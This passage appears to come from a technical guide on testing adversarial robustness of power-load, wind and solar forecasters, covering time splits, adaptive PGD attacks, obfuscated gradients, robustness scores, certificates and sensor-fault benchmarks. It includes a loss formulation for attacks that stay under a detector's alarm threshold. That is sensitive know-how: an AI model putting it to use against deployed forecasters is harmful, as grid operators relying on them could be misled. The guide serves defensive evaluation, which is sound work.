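Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers soon break most defences against adversarial inputs, in large part because defences are hard to test properly. An operator should therefore examine how the supplier tested a forecaster, and try to break it before accepting it.

### Splitting the data by time

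The load study by Xu and Teng split the hours at random, with 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. Under such a split, 96% of test hours have at least one neighbouring hour in the training set and 64% have both, so a network can score well on a test hour by memorising its neighbours. The ordinary network's error was 5.81% on the training data and 6.07% on the test data. This small difference may only show that the two sets are alike, whereas under a split by time it would suggest that the model copes well with new data.

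They also removed outliers beyond three standard deviations, which may have discarded the heatwaves and cold spells when forecasts matter most.

A sound test uses the oldest data for training, a later period for choosing every setting and the latest period for reporting results. In their solar tests, Chen and colleagues trained on 2018 to 2022, validated on 2023 and tested on 2024, and they computed scaling constants from the training years only. The engineer should also drop any training window whose forecast hours run into the next period. The test period should cover every season. Heinrich and colleagues tested their single-farm wind models only on July to December 2013, which leaves out half the year.

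### Attacks adapted to the defence

The tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues take this rule from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle. They allow the defender to keep small secrets that are easy to replace and that the attacker can't extract, such as the fresh noise in randomized smoothing.

Standard attacks with default settings are not enough to test a claim of robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) develops new attacks on thirteen published defences. In most cases, this meant writing a better loss function, running the attack and using the result to improve the loss again.

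Suppose a load forecaster comes with a detector that raises an alarm when its score s(x′) exceeds a threshold τ. An adapted attack maximises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),y\big)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;s(x')-\tau\big)$$

The second term pushes the attack back whenever it would trigger the alarm. Heinrich and colleagues used the same method, with λ = 1,000, to keep false wind forecasts within chosen limits. The attacks by Anand and Pappas stop at the first alarm, so they can't move along the edge of the allowed region to a more damaging input, and the reported errors under attack may be too low.

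The tester should keep doubling the number of PGD steps until the error stops rising, and start the attack from several random points. Heinrich and colleagues left out random starts because they made no significant difference in preliminary tests. Random starts may matter for another model, since PGD can get stuck where a ReLU network is flat.

The test should also include separate attacks to raise and to lower the forecast, because PGD on the squared error usually pushes the forecast further in the direction in which it is already wrong. Suppose a forecast is 100 MW too low, and an attacker can lower it by 200 MW or raise it by 500 MW. PGD from the clean input finds the error of 300 MW and misses the error of 400 MW. Xu and Teng found some hours when blocking inputs could only raise the forecast, so a test with only downward attacks would have counted those hours as fully robust. The test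 needs a pair of attacks for each hour, for the daily total and for each important ramp.

All these attacks must stay inside the perturbation set that the supplier claims to cover. A successful attack outside that set may show that the claim is too narrow to be useful, but it does not refute the claim.

### Hidden gradients

PGD can miss damaging inputs when the model's gradient isn't useful. Suppose a forecaster rounds the temperature to the nearest whole degree and then adds 40 MW per degree. Its forecast changes only in steps, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point. If PGD starts at the true temperature of 25 °C with a radius of 1 °C, it finds a shift of 0 MW, but raising the temperature to 26 °C shifts the forecast by 40 MW.

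Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on this effect. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They describe three causes and a remedy for each:

- **Steps with no usable gradient, such as rounding or sorting values into bins.** The attacker runs the real model forwards but uses a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. In the example, ignoring the rounding gives a slope of 40 MW per degree, and PGD goes to 26 °C.
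- **Randomness.** A gradient from one noisy copy is unreliable, so the attacker averages gradients over many copies. A fair attack on a smoothed forecaster needs this.
- **Very long computations, in which gradients vanish or explode.** The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid the long chain. A recurrent forecaster that reads a long history may have the same weakness.

They also list five warning signs, which a tester can adapt to forecasting:

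| Warning sign | Check on a forecaster |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack | Compare the errors after 1 step and after 100 |
| An attack without gradients does more damage than PGD | Run a query-based attack on the same inputs |
| Random sampling finds worse inputs than PGD | Try 100,000 random changes within the radius |
| A larger radius doesn't increase the error | Plot the error at radii well beyond the claimed one |
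| An attack with no limit fails | Allow any weather on record, and check that the attack reaches the most extreme forecasts the model gives for that date and hour |

The pretrained forecaster TimeMoE showed the second sign in the tests described earlier. Gradient-free attacks also need care. In the rounding example, changing the temperature by 0.1 °C in either direction has no effect, so the tester should try step sizes up to the full radius.

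Passing all five checks doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. For a small ReLU network, an exact search with mixed-integer programming determines whether the robustness claim is true without using gradients.

### Error by radius, hour and season

The error at one radius can't show whether a model fails gradually or suddenly. An evaluation should plot error against radius, starting at zero and continuing past the claimed radius. A useful comparison is a forecaster that uses only the calendar, which an attacker can't influence. At radii where the attacked model does worse than the calendar forecaster, the operator would do better to ignore the vulnerable inputs.

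A daily average can hide large errors in the hours that matter. An average error under attack of 200 MW could mean 150 MW in 22 hours and 750 MW in the two hours of the evening peak. A paper should therefore report errors by hour and by season. For solar power, Chen and colleagues divide the error by clear-sky output, because more sun makes midday errors larger. This relative error also varies by location. In forecasts 24 hours ahead with simulated errors in the weather inputs, it was 0.15 to 0.17 in an arid US zone and 0.26 to 0.31 in a humid continental one, depending on the model.

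### Robustness scores

Heinrich and colleagues proposed three scores for targeted attacks, each between 0 (very vulnerable) and 1 (very robust). Let ŷ be the clean forecast, ŷ′ the attacked forecast, y the true value and t the attacker's target. The performance robustness score (PRS) measures how much the attack increases the error:

$$\mathrm{PRS}=\min\!\left(1,\;\exp\!\Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat y',y)}{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat y,y)}\Big)\right)$$

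The deformation robustness score (DRS) measures how much closer the forecast moves to the attacker's target:

$$\mathrm{DRS}=\min\!\left(1,\;\exp\!\Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat y,t)}{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat y',t)}\Big)\right)$$

The total adversarial robustness score (TARS) is normally the harmonic mean of PRS and DRS, 2 × PRS × DRS / (PRS + DRS), which is low if either score is low. A weight in the full formula lets the user emphasise one of the two scores.

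Suppose an attack raises a wind forecast's error from 5% to 10% of capacity. Then PRS = exp(1 − 10/5) ≈ 0.37. The attacker wants to create a false ramp, and the attack reduces the forecast's distance from that target from 30% to 24%. Then DRS = exp(1 − 30/24) ≈ 0.78 and TARS ≈ 0.50.

The scores can mislead because they are relative to the model's own clean error. An attack that raises the error from 1% to 3% of capacity on a calm day gives a PRS of 0.14. An attack that raises it from 10% to 20% on a stormy day gives a higher PRS, 0.37, although it adds five times as much error. A model that always returns the same number gets a perfect 1 on all three scores.

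Averaging over windows also hides how much the scores vary. An average TARS of 0.7 could mean 0.7 every day, or 1 on 70% of days and 0 on the rest. Heinrich and colleagues therefore also report the distribution of scores. After adversarial training, the 25th percentile for their national model was above 0.55 for every target, but attacks still succeeded on individual windows. A report should give the errors in megawatts alongside the scores, and results for the worst few percent of windows as well as the average.

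### Checking a certificate

The first check is to attack the certified model inside its certified radius. If an attack breaks a deterministic bound, the proof or the code has a mistake. A smoothing certificate can fail, but only at the stated rate. At 99.9% confidence per day, five or more failures in 1,000 independent test days would happen by chance less than 0.5% of the time.

The second check is whether the certified model is the one in use. Rescaling inputs, filling gaps differently, storing weights at lower precision or retraining can change the forecast and may invalidate the proof. With smoothing, the operator must run the smoothed model at the certified noise level, and the supplier should state the number of noisy copies and the confidence level for the whole window.

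The third check compares the bound with the strongest attack. Suppose the operator can tolerate a shift of 100 MW. The model passes this check if the bound is below 100 MW and fails if an attack moves the forecast by more than 100 MW. In the earlier example, the attack achieves 80 MW and the bound is 120 MW, so the test is inconclusive, and the supplier needs a tighter proof or the tester needs a stronger attack.

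### Does a certificate amount to security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, mainly because an attacked input can also have a certificate. For a classifier, a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label. It doesn't show whether the current label is correct or whether someone has already altered the input.

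This objection is weaker for forecasts, because a certificate around an altered input limits how far the attack can have moved the forecast, provided the attacker stayed within the radius. If the attacker raised temperatures by 5 °C and the radius is 1 °C, the certificate is valid around the false input but offers no protection against the attack.

An operator can match a certificate's radius to a data check. Suppose two independent weather services normally agree to within 1 °C, and the operator rejects any temperature from the first that is more than 1 °C from the second's value. An accepted temperature can then differ from the untampered one by at most 2 °C, so a certificate with a radius of 2 °C covers every attack that passes the check. The guarantee fails if the attacker controls both services, or if they disagree more than usual on a stormy day.

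Cullen and colleagues raise further objections:

- **Attackers can use another norm.** Converting the radius to the attacker's norm solves this, but the result may be too small to use, as with the Euclidean radii for long load histories.
- **Certificates can help attackers.** Their sizes show where damaging inputs can't be, so Cullen and colleagues would restrict them to trusted users. This gives little protection against an attacker who has the weights and can compute the certificates directly.
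- **Software can break the guarantee.** Researchers have developed floating-point attacks on differential privacy, another technique with mathematical guarantees. Cullen and colleagues want open, audited code for certificates as well.
- **Users may relax other precautions.** People who hear "guaranteed" may neglect monitoring and access control.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate improves security even if it doesn't make a system fully secure, but they think "security theatre" is the likelier result when suppliers market certificates as guarantees. Carlini and colleagues defend norm-bounded tests on other grounds. These tests don't match real threats well, but they are precise enough for an experiment to refute a claim, and a model that fails them will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

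For a grid operator, the argument mostly concerns how to word the claim. An engineer can check and use "No change of up to 1 °C in any temperature shifts the forecast for any hour by more than 300 MW", but not "Certified secure".

### Sensor faults

Some ordinary faults produce errors much larger than a proof can cover. If a meter's clock slips by an hour during a morning ramp of 400 MW per hour, each reading is wrong by about 400 MW but still looks normal. The smoothing certificate in the earlier load example covered about 10 MW per reading.

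Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, test forecasters on eight simulated faults:

- Four change the values: drift, weakened signals, noise and spikes.
- Two distort the timing, by stretching or compressing part of the series.
- Two remove information, through a stuck sensor or missing data.

Each fault ranges from negligible to severe, and the benchmark averages over that range. It then reports the clean error, the error under the model's worst fault and the ratio of the two. The table shows mean squared errors for forecasts of one wind turbine's power over six hours:

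| Forecaster | Clean error | Error under worst fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 0.389 | 0.514 | 1.32 |
| ModernTCN (convolutional) | 0.336 | 0.397 | 1.18 |
| GRU (recurrent) | 0.346 | 0.368 | 1.06 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.401 | 0.466 | 1.16 |

ModernTCN had the lowest clean error, but the GRU was the better choice if sensors fail often. A low ratio of error under faults to clean error can reflect a poor clean forecast. Chronos-2 had the second-lowest ratio of the seven forecasters tested, but its error under faults was higher than that of all five networks trained on the turbine's data.

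PGD adversarial training helped against these faults even though none of them is an adversarial attack. On the turbine data, it lowered the worst-fault error by about 6% on average across the five networks and slightly lowered the clean error. On road-traffic data, it lowered both errors but raised the ratio of worst-fault error to clean error, because the clean error fell proportionally more. Applying randomized smoothing to an already trained model had almost no effect on the turbine forecasts.

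The benchmark also shows why one training run isn't enough. Windmann and colleagues trained the transformer PatchTST three times on air-quality data. The clean error stayed between 0.330 and 0.338, but the worst-fault ratios were 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35, so clean error alone would not have identified the fragile version.

The faults occur one at a time, and their severity doesn't match any particular site. Windmann and colleagues say the scores can't certify safety, and recommend testing against faults recorded at the actual site.

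### Errors in weather forecasts

Sunlight forecasts are never exactly right, and their errors persist from hour to hour. In the US weather model that Chen and colleagues used as a guide, the correlation between one hour's error and the next hour's averaged about 0.5. They tested six solar forecasting models on simulated plants in five climate zones.

LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, was the most accurate model when the weather inputs were perfect. Its error rose quickly as the weather errors grew, and the recurrent GRU and the transformer PatchTST became more accurate than it. When the weather errors were independent from hour to hour, PatchTST became the most accurate model in one humid zone once they reached about 6% of clear-sky sunlight. When the errors had a correlation of 0.7, they had to be considerably larger before the sequence models outperformed LightGBM.

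Averaging helps explain the difference. The average of six independent hourly errors is typically 41% as large as a single error. With a correlation of 0.7 between neighbouring hours, it is 75% as large, so a model that combines many hours benefits much less from averaging. LightGBM treats each hour separately, so its error barely changed with the correlation. A test with independent noise therefore makes sequence models look more robust than they would be in operation.

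The study used one test year, one random seed and simulated power output, so its exact crossover points may not hold at real plants. The errors it tested were also random. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials, so an operator still needs attacks or proofs to assess the worst case.

### What a sound report contains

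- The training, validation and test dates, with a test period that covers every season
- The perturbation set in physical units, and the reasons for its size
- Clean errors for the robust model, an ordinary model and a calendar-only forecaster
- The attacks, including their steps, random starts, directions and adaptation to the defence
- At least one gradient-free attack, and a plot of error against radius
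- Errors in megawatts by hour and season, with the worst windows and several training runs
- For a certificate, the bound for each hour, total and ramp, the confidence level, and the strongest attack inside the radius
- Results under sensor faults and persistent weather errors
- The code and the exact version of the model that will run
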